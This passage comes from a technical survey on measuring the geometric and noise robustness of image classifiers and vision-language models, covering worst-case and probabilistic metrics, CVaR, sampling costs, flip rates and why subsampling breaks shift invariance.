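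Noise strength controls this trade-off. Weaker noise (σ = 0.25) raised original accuracy to 55.6% but cut certified accuracy to 9.8%. Stronger noise (σ = 1) lowered original accuracy to 32.2% and certified accuracy to 20.0%. A developer who chose σ by original accuracy would pick the setting with the lowest certified accuracy.

These figures are for rotation alone, so they can't be compared directly with the results from the combined grid of Engstrom and colleagues. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) covers rotation, shifting and scaling together on large ImageNet classifiers.

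### Vision-language models in 2026

Many current image recognition systems are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. They are much better than the 2017 classifiers at naming objects, but they still have trouble with rotation.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. All six models picked the right object from a list of seven for 100% of the photographs and at least 94.5% of the sketches. These results are weaker evidence of invariance than they seem, because each prompt showed the original picture together with the rotated one, so a model could name the object from the upright copy.

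The models did much worse when they had to say whether rotating the first image could produce the second. Qiu and colleagues also tried this with printed letters and with handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, at angles from 10 to 90 degrees. A separate test asked whether two characters of different sizes were the same. Half of the pairs matched, so guessing gives 50%:

| Model | Rotated photos | Rotated sketches | Rotated printed letters | Rotated characters, 50 scripts | Rescaled printed letters | Rescaled characters, 50 scripts |
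| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 92.3% | 74.3% | 75.6% | 98.8% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7% | 86.5% | 89.3% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.7% | 57.3% | 52.7% | 54.2% | 99.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.6% | 52.8% | 65.8% | 56.6% | 98.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4% | 52.3% | 51.1% | 50.7% | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 51.0% | 100% | 76.1% |

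Models handle changes of size easily for familiar letters and less easily for unfamiliar ones. Rotation is harder in nearly every case. The scores near 50% come from models that almost always answer "no". For example, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected every pair of handwritten English letters, matching or not, so its answers were perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance.

Some of the difficulty comes from the prompt. Adding two worked examples to it raised the share of rotated Malayalam characters that GPT-5.2 recognized from 34% to 85%, with little loss of accuracy on pairs that didn't match. The same examples did not help Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The task also requires more than invariance, since a model can correctly label a rotated picture of a dog without being able to tell that it is a rotation of the original.

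*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) comes closer to the older tests by asking ordinary questions about altered images. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the picture, a vertical flip lowered the scores of nine open models by 10.3 points on average, and a left-right flip lowered them by 6.9. Rotation, even at its highest setting, lowered scores less on average than the vertical flip. Some of the loss from flips may be legitimate, because a left-right flip changes the correct answer to a question about what is on the left.

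Saxena and colleagues also report a "worst-case drop" for each model, which is the largest fall in accuracy on the whole test set caused by any one of 133 alterations. For Qwen3-VL-8B it is 30.2 points, from 90.2% to 60.0%. The model's per-image worst-case accuracy over all 133 alterations can't be higher than 60.0% and is probably much lower. The largest drops came from enlarging images and from elastic distortion, which bends the picture locally.

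Models also reason poorly about rotation. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) asked two small open models what text in an image would look like after a half turn. Across five wordings of the question, neither got more than 2.1% right, even when the prompt explained the rule. In *WOVEN* (2026), which asks models to reason about changes in a scene, 28 of 29 models scored 8 to 55 points higher on questions about straight-line movement than on questions about turning.

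For the newest models, the best evidence on consistency comes from a different family of transformations. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks in groups of four closely related versions, with changes such as new names or a different visual layout. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly, but they averaged only 85.8% of groups when a group counted only if the model was right on four attempts at each of the four versions. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual tasks such as counting objects or identifying colours.

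## Measures between the average and the worst case

Average and worst-case accuracy each reduce an image's pattern of successes and failures to one number. Worst-case accuracy counts an image that the classifier gets wrong at one point on the 775-point grid of rotations and shifts the same as an image it gets wrong at 700 points. The family average separates those two images, but it doesn't show how errors are distributed across the test set. The average is the same if the classifier misclassifies each of a hundred images at 10% of the grid points, or if it misclassifies ten of them at every point and the other ninety at none.

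In practice, failures are spread unevenly across images. Engstrom and colleagues counted the failing grid points for each image that the classifier got right in its original position. Most images had only a few, but a significant share, about 10% of the digits in their MNIST example, failed at 20% or more of the grid.

### Tolerating a small share of errors

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed counting an image as a success if the classifier is right on nearly all of its perturbed versions. The evaluator states a probability distribution over the transformations and a tolerance ρ (rho). If pᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels image i under a random transformation from that distribution, then

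pass rate at ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[pᵢ ≤ ρ]

On the 775-point grid with equal weights, ρ = 0 requires the classifier to be right at every point, so the pass rate equals worst-case accuracy. A tolerance of 1% allows up to seven failing points. If the angle can take any value in a range, the pass rate at ρ = 0 and worst-case accuracy can differ slightly. An image misclassified only at exactly 17 degrees has a failure probability of zero, because a random draw almost never lands on that exact angle. It passes at ρ = 0 but still lowers worst-case accuracy.

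Raising ρ never lowers the pass rate, and at ρ = 1 every image passes. Evaluators who have already run a full grid can plot the pass rate for every ρ without running the classifier again. The curve starts at worst-case accuracy at ρ = 0, and the area under it equals the family average.

The table shows two invented classifiers, C and D, on five images. Each of the first five rows gives the share of transformations in the family that cause each classifier to misclassify that image.

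| | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Image 2 | 0.5% | 25% |
| Image 3 | 4% | 25% |
| Image 4 | 4% | 25% |
| Image 5 | 91.5% | 25% |
| Family average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 20% | 20% |
| Pass rate at ρ = 1% | 40% | 20% |
| Pass rate at ρ = 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Pass rate at ρ = 30% | 80% | 100% |

C and D tie on both the average and the worst case. C is much better at small tolerances, because three of its four imperfect images rarely fail. D is better at a tolerance of 30%, because its moderate failure rates are all within that limit, while C's fifth image still doesn't pass.

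Robey and colleagues ran their main experiment on pixel noise rather than rotations. They changed each pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph by a random amount, up to 8/255 of the brightness range, and compared several ways of training the same network. Their own method concentrates on the most damaging random perturbations of each training image. The last column shows accuracy under noise found by gradient search.

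| Training | Original | Average over random noise | Pass rate, ρ = 10% | Pass rate, ρ = 5% | Pass rate, ρ = 1% | Searched noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 86.35% | 84.20% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Random noise added | 94.21% | 91.15% | 86.35% | 84.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial noise added | 84.38% | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.90% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.82% | 93.77% | 91.45% | 90.63% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

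The new method leads at all three tolerances and loses little accuracy on the original images. It is the worst of the four when a gradient search chooses the noise. Most photographs must therefore have failures that random draws almost never hit but a gradient search finds easily. The order of the older methods also depends on ρ, with standard training beating adversarial training at 10% and 5% but losing at 1%.

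The gap between 88.55% and 0.71% looks strange for a tolerance as strict as 1%, but the geometry of pixel noise explains much of it. Robey and colleagues analysed a simple case with two classes, a linear classifier and perturbations drawn evenly from a ball of radius ε in d dimensions. Such a classifier fails only if the perturbation moves the image far enough in one particular direction. Someone choosing the perturbation can move it the full distance ε. A random perturbation spreads its length over all d directions, and with probability 1 − ρ it moves the image in the critical direction by less than about

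ε Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. At ρ = 1% the formula gives about 0.04ε, so an image needs only 4% of the clearance that would protect it from a deliberate choice. Even at ρ = one in a million it needs less than 9%. For pixel noise, then, small tolerances remain far from the worst case. The formula assumes many dimensions and doesn't apply to rotations and shifts, which have three parameters.

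Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, repeated the comparison as part of a benchmark of 229 trained models and concluded instead that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it. They criticized Robey and colleagues' code for including images that the network misclassified to begin with, and computed pass rates only over images it originally classified correctly. The third column below is the product of the first two, which converts their CIFAR-10 results back to a share of all test images.

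| Training | Original accuracy | Pass rate at ρ = 1%, originally correct images only | Originally correct and passing, share of all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Random noise added | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Method of Robey and colleagues | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial noise added | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training ranks first in the second column and last in the third. It makes the network very stable on the images it classifies correctly, but there are fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues rightly argue that being "robustly wrong" is worth nothing. But the formula published by Robey and colleagues compares every prediction with the correct label, so a consistently misclassified image fails and gets no credit for being included in the denominator.

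The retest also showed that plain random noise did better than the specialized method in both columns, while taking 3 seconds per pass through the training data compared with 61. Adversarial training has an advantage under stronger noise. At four times the noise level, its average accuracy, again over all the images it originally got right, is about 80%, compared with 66% for random-noise training.

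### The choice of distribution

A pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of transformations used to compute it. Suppose a classifier gets an image right at every angle up to 24 degrees in either direction and wrong from there to 30. If all angles up to 30 degrees are equally likely, the classifier is wrong 20% of the time. If the angles follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, cut off at 30, it is wrong about 1.4% of the time. At ρ = 5%, the image fails under the first distribution and passes under the second. Its worst-case result is the same under both, because the set of allowed angles is the same.

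Zhang and colleagues measured this effect with three kinds of pixel noise. At a noise level of 0.1, their standard CIFAR-10 model kept the correct label on 61.7% of perturbed images under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.2% under Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values. These averages cover only images the model originally classified correctly. For the adversarially trained model, all three figures were between 94% and 97%, so the choice of noise mattered much less.

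The distribution over transformations is usually a guess about future use. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) warns that a badly chosen one can understate the true risk, and proposes learning a pessimistic distribution from data. This helps if the data resemble the conditions of use, but a camera that later comes loose from its mount can produce angles the data did not contain.

### Averaging over the worst share

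The pass rate has a sharp cutoff. At ρ = 5%, an image that fails 4.9% of the time passes and one that fails 5.1% of the time does not. The pass rate also ignores everything inside the tolerated share. The tail average, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR), avoids both problems by averaging the loss over the worst share α of the transformations for each image.

Suppose that, of ten equally likely rotations of an image, eight give a loss of 0.1 and the other two give losses of 1 and 3. With α = 20%, the tail average is the mean of 1 and 3, which is 2. The threshold for the same α, the smallest value that the loss exceeds at most 20% of the time, is 0.1. If the largest loss rises from 3 to 30, the threshold stays at 0.1 and the tail average rises to 15.5.

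If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, an image with failure probability p has a tail error of p/α, capped at 1. Tail accuracy is 1 minus the mean tail error across images. At α = 100% it equals the family average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches worst-case accuracy, again apart from failures with probability zero. With α = 10%, classifier C's tail errors are 0%, 5%, 40%, 40% and 100%, so its tail accuracy is 63%. Classifier D's tail errors are 0% on the first image and 100% on the other four, so its tail accuracy is 20%.

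Robey and colleagues used the tail average mainly for training, because the pass rate changes in jumps and gives an optimizer little to follow. The tail average can be written as a minimum over a single number a:

CVaR = minₐ { a + E[max(loss − a, 0)] / α }

At the minimum, a is the threshold that separates the worst share α of losses from the rest, and the second term adds the average excess above it. The training program draws random perturbations of an image, adjusts a, and then changes the network to reduce the losses above a. The tail average is never below the threshold, so lowering the average also keeps the threshold down. Robey and colleagues write CVaR₀.₉₅ for the mean over the worst 5%, but other authors write CVaR(0.20) for the mean over the worst 20%.

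The tail average can reveal differences that a pass probability misses. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) tested a small digit classifier with 98% test accuracy under several noise distributions. The probability of a correct answer was at its maximum for several of them, but the average margin over the worst 20% of cases still differed. It was largest for uniform noise, smaller but positive for most others, and negative for the t-distribution, which produces occasional very large values.

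### Estimating one image's failure probability

All of these measures depend on pᵢ, which evaluators usually have to estimate by sampling. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, treat 1 − pᵢ as a measure in its own right, the average-case robustness of a single input. They define it as the probability that random noise leaves the prediction unchanged, so an image can score well even if the prediction is wrong. They use it to identify vulnerable images and to show that standard models are much more robust on some classes than on others.

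An estimate of p from M random draws has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/M). For p = 1%, 100 draws give an error of about one percentage point, as large as p itself, and 10,000 draws give 0.1 points. Han and colleagues found that estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks took about 10,000 draws per image to stabilize. Earlier work on smoothed classifiers used 100,000 draws.

For MNIST, Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image, so an image passed at a tolerance of ρ = 1% if at most one draw failed. An image with a true failure rate of 2%, twice the tolerance, would still pass about 40% of the time, and an image exactly at the tolerance would fail the test 26% of the time. Some of these errors cancel out over a large test set, but the result for any one borderline image is unreliable.

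The number of draws needed depends on the question. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most ρ, it is enough to see no failures in about 3/ρ draws. Estimating p to within ±ρ is far more expensive if the evaluator relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error that requires ln(2/δ)/(2ρ²) draws for a confidence of 1 − δ:

| ρ | Draws without a failure, to show p ≤ ρ | Draws to estimate p within ±ρ (Hoeffding) |
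| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 185 |
| 1% | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.8 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 184 million |

Many images need fewer draws than the bound suggests, because they are clearly safe or clearly unsafe after a few hundred. But stopping early is risky with the ordinary inequality, because an evaluator who checks after every draw has many chances to stop on a lucky run. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) uses a version of the inequality that stays valid whenever the sampling stops. The paper applies it to rotations, shifts and colour changes, and the method needs only the classifier's outputs. It counts a transformed image as stable only if every label's score has moved by less than half the gap between the top two scores. This guarantees that the label stays the same, but it also rejects some images whose label would not have changed.

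Plain sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reviews alternatives, including multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. This method first estimates how often a random perturbation reduces the correct label's lead below some level. It then samples among those perturbations to estimate how often the lead falls below a lower level, and repeats this until the label changes. For example, a one-in-a-million failure can be split into six steps that each have a probability of one in ten, which is easy to measure.

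Han and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by replacing the classifier near an image with a linear approximation. With two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the probability that the predicted label stays the same is Φ(distance to the boundary / σ). An image two σ from the boundary keeps its label 97.7% of the time. With more classes, the formula has to account for several boundaries at once. The approximation gets worse as the noise or the curvature of the boundary increases. It would be a poor fit for large rotations, where a classifier can go from right to wrong and back within a few degrees.

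### Distance to the nearest failure

Another measure is how far one must transform an image before the classifier changes its label. This requires a way to compare different transformations, such as a rotation of 10 degrees and a shift of 3 pixels, but not a fixed range of angles or a probability distribution.

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, compare them by how much they change the picture. The direct difference between the pixels of two images is a poor guide, because it stops growing once a shifted object no longer overlaps its old position. A slight shift of a thin object and a large rotation combined with a shift can then look equally far from the original. Fawzi and Frossard instead treat all transformed versions of an image as points on a surface and measure along it. They add up the small pixel changes on the way from one version to another and take the shortest route. An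 image's score is

the shortest distance from x to any t(x) with f(t(x)) ≠ f(x), divided by the size of x

where the size of x is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The classifier's score is the mean over images. A higher score means more invariance, whether or not the original label was correct.

To find the shortest route, the Manitest program lays a grid over the transformations, with steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale. Starting at the original image, it repeatedly moves to the unvisited grid point closest to that image, checks the classifier's label there and updates the distances to the neighbouring points. Because it visits points in order of distance, the first changed label it finds is the nearest one on the grid, up to small errors in the computed distances.

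On MNIST, a convolutional network and a classifier built on scattering features, which are designed to be stable under small deformations, had almost the same test error (0.7% and 0.8%). The scattering classifier was clearly more invariant to shifts, with a score of 2.1 against the network's 1.7, but slightly less invariant to rotation combined with scaling, with 1.8 against 1.9.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. ManiFool, the gradient method from *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaces the grid with a local search. At each step it computes which small change to the pixels would most reduce the current label's score lead over a competing label, keeps only the part of that change that a rotation, shift or other allowed transformation can produce, and moves the image that way. It stops when the label changes. It repeats the search for each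 likely competing label and keeps the misclassified image nearest the original.

On 1,000 MNIST digits with shifts, rotation and scaling combined, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image and Manitest took 29.5, with almost equal average distances (1.26 and 1.25). For shifts alone, the averages were 1.68 for ManiFool and 1.54 for Manitest, so ManiFool's local search overestimated the distance by about 9%. ManiFool was fast enough to test ImageNet networks. Ranking those networks by nearest failure gave a somewhat different order from ranking them by random transformations of equal length. Two of the deeper networks, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, did better relative to the VGG family under the random transformations.

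Engstrom and colleagues objected that such distances are harder to interpret than a stated range of angles and shifts. A user cannot tell from a score of 1.7 how many degrees of tilt are safe, and the same rotation has a different length for each image. They also doubted that ManiFool's local search comes close to the nearest failure. The 9% gap on MNIST is reassuring, but it comes from a small network on an easy dataset. If ManiFool misses nearer failures on ImageNet, its scores there are too high, possibly by different amounts for different networks.

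This second objection does not apply to Manitest, which searches systematically, although its 9-degree steps can skip a narrow band of failing angles. Both methods also measure only how close the nearest failure is, so an image that fails only at 3 degrees scores lower than one that fails at every angle beyond 10 degrees.

### Choosing a measure for the use

The family average is usually enough when transformations arise by chance and errors do little harm, as in sorting holiday photographs, provided its weights match the conditions of use. The pass rate also shows whether the errors fall on a few images or on many. This matters if each image belongs to a different customer, because a customer whose image fails 90% of the time will usually get another error after retaking the picture.

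Rare but serious failures call for a small ρ or a tail average. Zhao argues that safety work generally requires an acceptably low risk rather than zero risk, and that the acceptable level has to be set for the whole system, including its backups and human oversight. The required ρ can be very small. If a system classifies a million images a year and its owner can accept one failure a year, ρ has to be about one in a million, and ruling out a higher failure probability by plain sampling would take about three million draws for each test image. The tail average is the better choice if some errors are more serious than others, because the evaluator can use an error's severity as the loss.

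The probability of each failure matters less when someone is searching for failures. A person who can only guess still needs about 1/pᵢ attempts on average, so pᵢ remains informative. A person who has access to the network's gradients, or time to try the whole grid, may succeed if even one failure exists, and evaluators then have to report worst-case accuracy under the strongest search they can run. The search also has to suit the model. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) found that in reinforcement learning, the attack settings that did the most damage to one agent were often ineffective against another, so a test with only a few settings can overstate robustness.

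## One-pixel shifts: how often the prediction changes

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved an image by one pixel and checked whether the network's prediction changed. This test compares predictions with each other, whereas most of the measures so far compare them with correct labels.

The experiment tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Researchers commonly assumed that this design, or training on randomly cropped images, made such networks insensitive to small shifts. The networks in the study are now old, but researchers still run the same kind of test on current models.

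### Four ways to change an image by one pixel

The networks expect images of a fixed size, usually 224 by 224 pixels, and photographs come in many sizes. Azulay and Weiss used the step that fits a photograph to this frame to make pairs of nearly identical images:

| Protocol | First image | Second image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crop | A random square from the photograph, resized to 224 × 224 | The same, with the square moved diagonally by one pixel |
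| Black background | The photograph with its shorter side reduced to 100 pixels, at a random place on black | The same, with the photograph moved by one pixel |
| Filled background | As above, but with a weighted average of nearby photograph pixels in place of each black pixel | The same, with the photograph moved by one pixel |
| Rescaling | As in the black-background protocol | The same, with the photograph one pixel larger |

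People cannot see the difference between the two images in a pair. Cropping can remove useful parts of the photograph, while the other protocols keep all of it but produce unusual-looking images. Both images in a pair are cropped or shrunk in the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of the one-pixel shift. If shrinking a photograph makes the network mistake a dog for a cat in both images, that error doesn't count as a change in prediction.

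Azulay and Weiss applied the protocols to 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They used six ready-trained networks, three each from the software packages PyTorch and Keras. Their first measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the network's top label changes. The second is the mean absolute change,

(1/N) Σᵢ |p(xᵢ′) − p(xᵢ)|

where xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the two images of a pair and p is the probability that the network gives to the label it ranked first for xᵢ. The second measure is useful because a flip can be trivial. If two labels have probabilities of 34% and 33%, a tiny change can swap them, and the flip rate counts this the same as a fall from 95% to 5%.

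| Network | Flip rate, crop | Flip rate, black background | Mean change, crop | Mean change, black background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |

With 1,000 images, each flip rate has a standard error of roughly one percentage point, so the differences among the three PyTorch networks mean little. The gap between the two versions of ResNet50 is much too large to be due to chance. The two versions share an architecture, so a flip rate evidently applies only to one particular trained network and the software around it.

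The mean change in probability covers all pairs, including those whose label didn't flip, so it gives only an upper bound on the mean change for pairs that flipped. For the PyTorch ResNet50 on black, the mean change is 0.086 and 20% of pairs flipped, so the mean change for flipped pairs is at most 0.086 / 0.20 = 0.43.

In these tests, Azulay and Weiss fixed the perturbation in advance and applied it to every image, rather than searching for a harmful shift. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) measured the effect of both random and worst-case one-pixel shifts of the crop. For ResNet50, a random shift changed the label on 5.5% of images, close to the earlier figure, and at least one of the allowed shifts changed it on 13.6%. For DINOv2, a more recent network trained on far more images, the rates were 2.4% and 6.6%.

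### What a flip rate adds and what it lacks

The flip rate can be computed without correct labels, so a company can measure it on unlabelled photographs from its own customers, which may look quite different from any public test set.

It also counts changes that cancel out in the accuracy. Saxena and colleagues split the accuracy loss of nine vision-language models into answers that went from right to wrong and answers that went from wrong to right. On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with images, evening out an image's brightness levels turned 2.7% of answers from right to wrong and 2.6% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, although 5.3% of the answers had changed, not counting any switches between two wrong answers. Their "flip rate" covers only changes from right to wrong, so it does require labels.

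High accuracy does not guarantee a low flip rate, even for recent models. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made slight changes to the exposure of images in M3CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
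| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The first two models are almost equally accurate, but one has more than twice the flip rate of the other. If both columns cover the same questions, most of Claude's flips were from right to wrong. Only 8.2% of its original answers were wrong, so these flips must account for at least 13.5% of all its answers. Jung and colleagues built their benchmark by searching for variants of each image that change a model's answer, using about 13 model calls per search, so their rates may not be comparable with those for a single fixed shift.

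The share of images whose prediction changes depends heavily on how many shifts are tried. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested eight sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels, in steps of four, with pixels that left one side re-entering on the other. A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time, but at least one of the eight changed it for 19% of images. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the figures were 7% and 17%. If each shift changed GPT-4o's answer independently, eight shifts at 8% each would affect about half of the images, so the changes must be concentrated on a minority of them.

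The main weakness of a flip rate is that it doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) tested a shift-invariant network on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs. Shifting the photographs never changed the network's predictions, but only 49.7% of them were correct. A low flip rate can also mean only that the perturbation was too weak to affect the model, as Jung and colleagues point out.

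Instability is still a useful warning that a model may be wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were much more likely to be right on images where no perturbation changed their answer. The stability of small open models also helped predict which questions larger commercial models would get right.

### Typical and atypical test images

The black-background protocol produced about three times as many flips as the crop protocol in the PyTorch networks. Azulay and Weiss asked whether the black border caused the difference or the networks were less stable on any unfamiliar image. They first varied the size of the photograph on the background. At about 220 pixels, close to the input size of most of the networks, a one-pixel change altered the prediction about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate rose to about 30% for the two more modern networks. This fits the explanation that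 the networks are less stable on unfamiliar images but doesn't prove it, because one pixel is also a larger fraction of a smaller photograph.

Their second experiment avoids that problem by using the crop protocol throughout. For each of 1,000 test images, they found the 10 most similar training images, comparing the features that ResNet50 computes just before its final layer. They defined the test image's typicality as its average similarity to those 10 images. Flip rates were near zero for the most typical images and near 30% for the least typical. Results were similar for all three networks tested.

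Azulay and Weiss attribute this to the habits of photographers. Nearly all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle. Training on random crops rewards a network for giving the same answer for every crop of such a picture, but not for doing so on pictures of a small terrier in the corner of a room. The network can therefore learn invariance only for images like those in its training set.

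Atypical images may also be harder to classify, and a shift changes a network's prediction more easily when its confidence is low. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence also predicted flips in other networks, though less well than typicality did. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the pattern.

The overall flip rate depends on the mix of test images. Suppose a network flips on 1% of typical images and 30% of atypical ones. Its overall flip rate is 3.9% on a test set with 10% atypical images and 15.5% on one with 50%. ImageNet's test photographs come from much the same sources as its training photographs, so a network's flip rate on them is probably lower than it would be on, say, images from a security camera. Evaluators can partly correct for this by reporting separate flip rates for images at different levels of similarity to the training set.

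The transformations used in training matter similarly. Azulay and Weiss trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 either without augmentation, with images randomly shrunk and shifted on a black background, or with images randomly enlarged and cropped. They measured one-pixel flip rates over a range of image sizes. Each augmentation reduced flips mainly within the range of transformations used in training. Neither seemed to make the network invariant to shifts in general, so a low flip rate under the training protocol is weak evidence of a low rate under any other.

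### Common and rare classes

Invariance also varies between classes. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* that networks transfer invariances poorly from one class to another. For example, a network that has learned to ignore lighting in thousands of cat pictures may not ignore it in dog pictures, even though lighting affects both in much the same way.

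The training data came from Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, with images removed until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. There were three versions of the data: one with rotated characters, one with varied background brightness, and one with thickened or thinned strokes. Each training image received one random transformation and kept it throughout training. Ordinary augmentation would have drawn a new transformation each time the image was used, which would have hidden the shortage of examples in the rare classes.

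Zhou and colleagues measured invariance by how much the predicted probabilities change. For an image x and its transformed copy t(x), they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σⱼ p(j | x) ln [ p(j | x) / p(j | t(x)) ]

where p(j | x) is the probability that the network gives to label j. They averaged this over images and transformations. The result is zero for a perfectly invariant network and rises as invariance falls. Like the flip rate, it ignores the correct label, but the two measures can disagree. If the probabilities of two labels go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the prediction stays the same and the divergence is 0.23. If they go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the prediction flips and the divergence is below 0.001.

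For all three kinds of transformation, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. Training more often on images from these classes helped somewhat but didn't remove the pattern. Zhou and colleagues then gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only the number of transformed copies. The pattern remained, so the main cause was the number of different transformations in a class's training images.

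An overall score can hide this weakness. The largest class supplied 61% of the training images, so its results would dominate the average on a test set with the same proportions. Zhou and colleagues instead calculated a separate score for each class.

They also trained a second network, without class labels, to imitate the transformations in the data, and used it to create more varied examples of rare classes. On a set of German traffic signs with very unequal class sizes, this raised accuracy, averaged equally over classes, from 64.5% to 75.2%. It did not help on iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species. In *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (2023), Singhal, Esteves and colleagues predict suitable transformations for each image separately, and likewise report the largest gains on rare classes.

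Zhou and colleagues left open why transfer is so poor. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) offers a theory for very wide networks trained on some classes under every rotation and others under only a few. The networks classify the missing rotations correctly only if the classes are distinct enough and the rotated copies lie close enough together. According to this theory, ordinary networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry from one class and applying it to another.

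### Why subsampling breaks shift invariance

A convolutional layer by itself handles shifts well. If an object moves one pixel to the right, the layer's map of responses moves by the same amount, and the sum over the whole map stays the same. But most networks also subsample, keeping only some of the responses, such as every second one, to save computation.

Suppose a filter responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at its centre, and the network keeps only the responses at even positions. If the eye is at an even position, the responses sum to 1. After a one-pixel shift, the response falls on an odd position and the network discards it, so the sum is 0. Repeated subsampling makes this worse. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks Azulay and Weiss tested, the combined subsampling factor is 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 60², or 3,600, is certain to leave the result unchanged.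 They also trained classifiers on the responses of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the prediction less than 5% of the time in the early layers, and more often in deeper ones.

Blurring the responses before subsampling reduces the problem, because each response then spreads over several positions and some of it always survives. The next step in the network can undo this benefit, as a one-dimensional example from Azulay and Weiss illustrates:

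| | Input | After blurring | Every second value | Values below 5 set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original signal | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 0 4 4 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Sum of the original | 1 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Signal shifted by one | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 0 6 0 0 |
| Sum of the shifted signal | 1 | 16 | 8 | 6 |

Networks need nonlinear steps to learn anything complicated. In tests by Azulay and Weiss, networks with added blurring still changed their prediction in about 15% of cases when a small photograph was placed on a background. A CIFAR-10 network without any subsampling was fully invariant to shifts, even at image sizes not used in training, and was about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling. Avoiding subsampling takes too much computation for large images.

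### Networks designed for shift invariance

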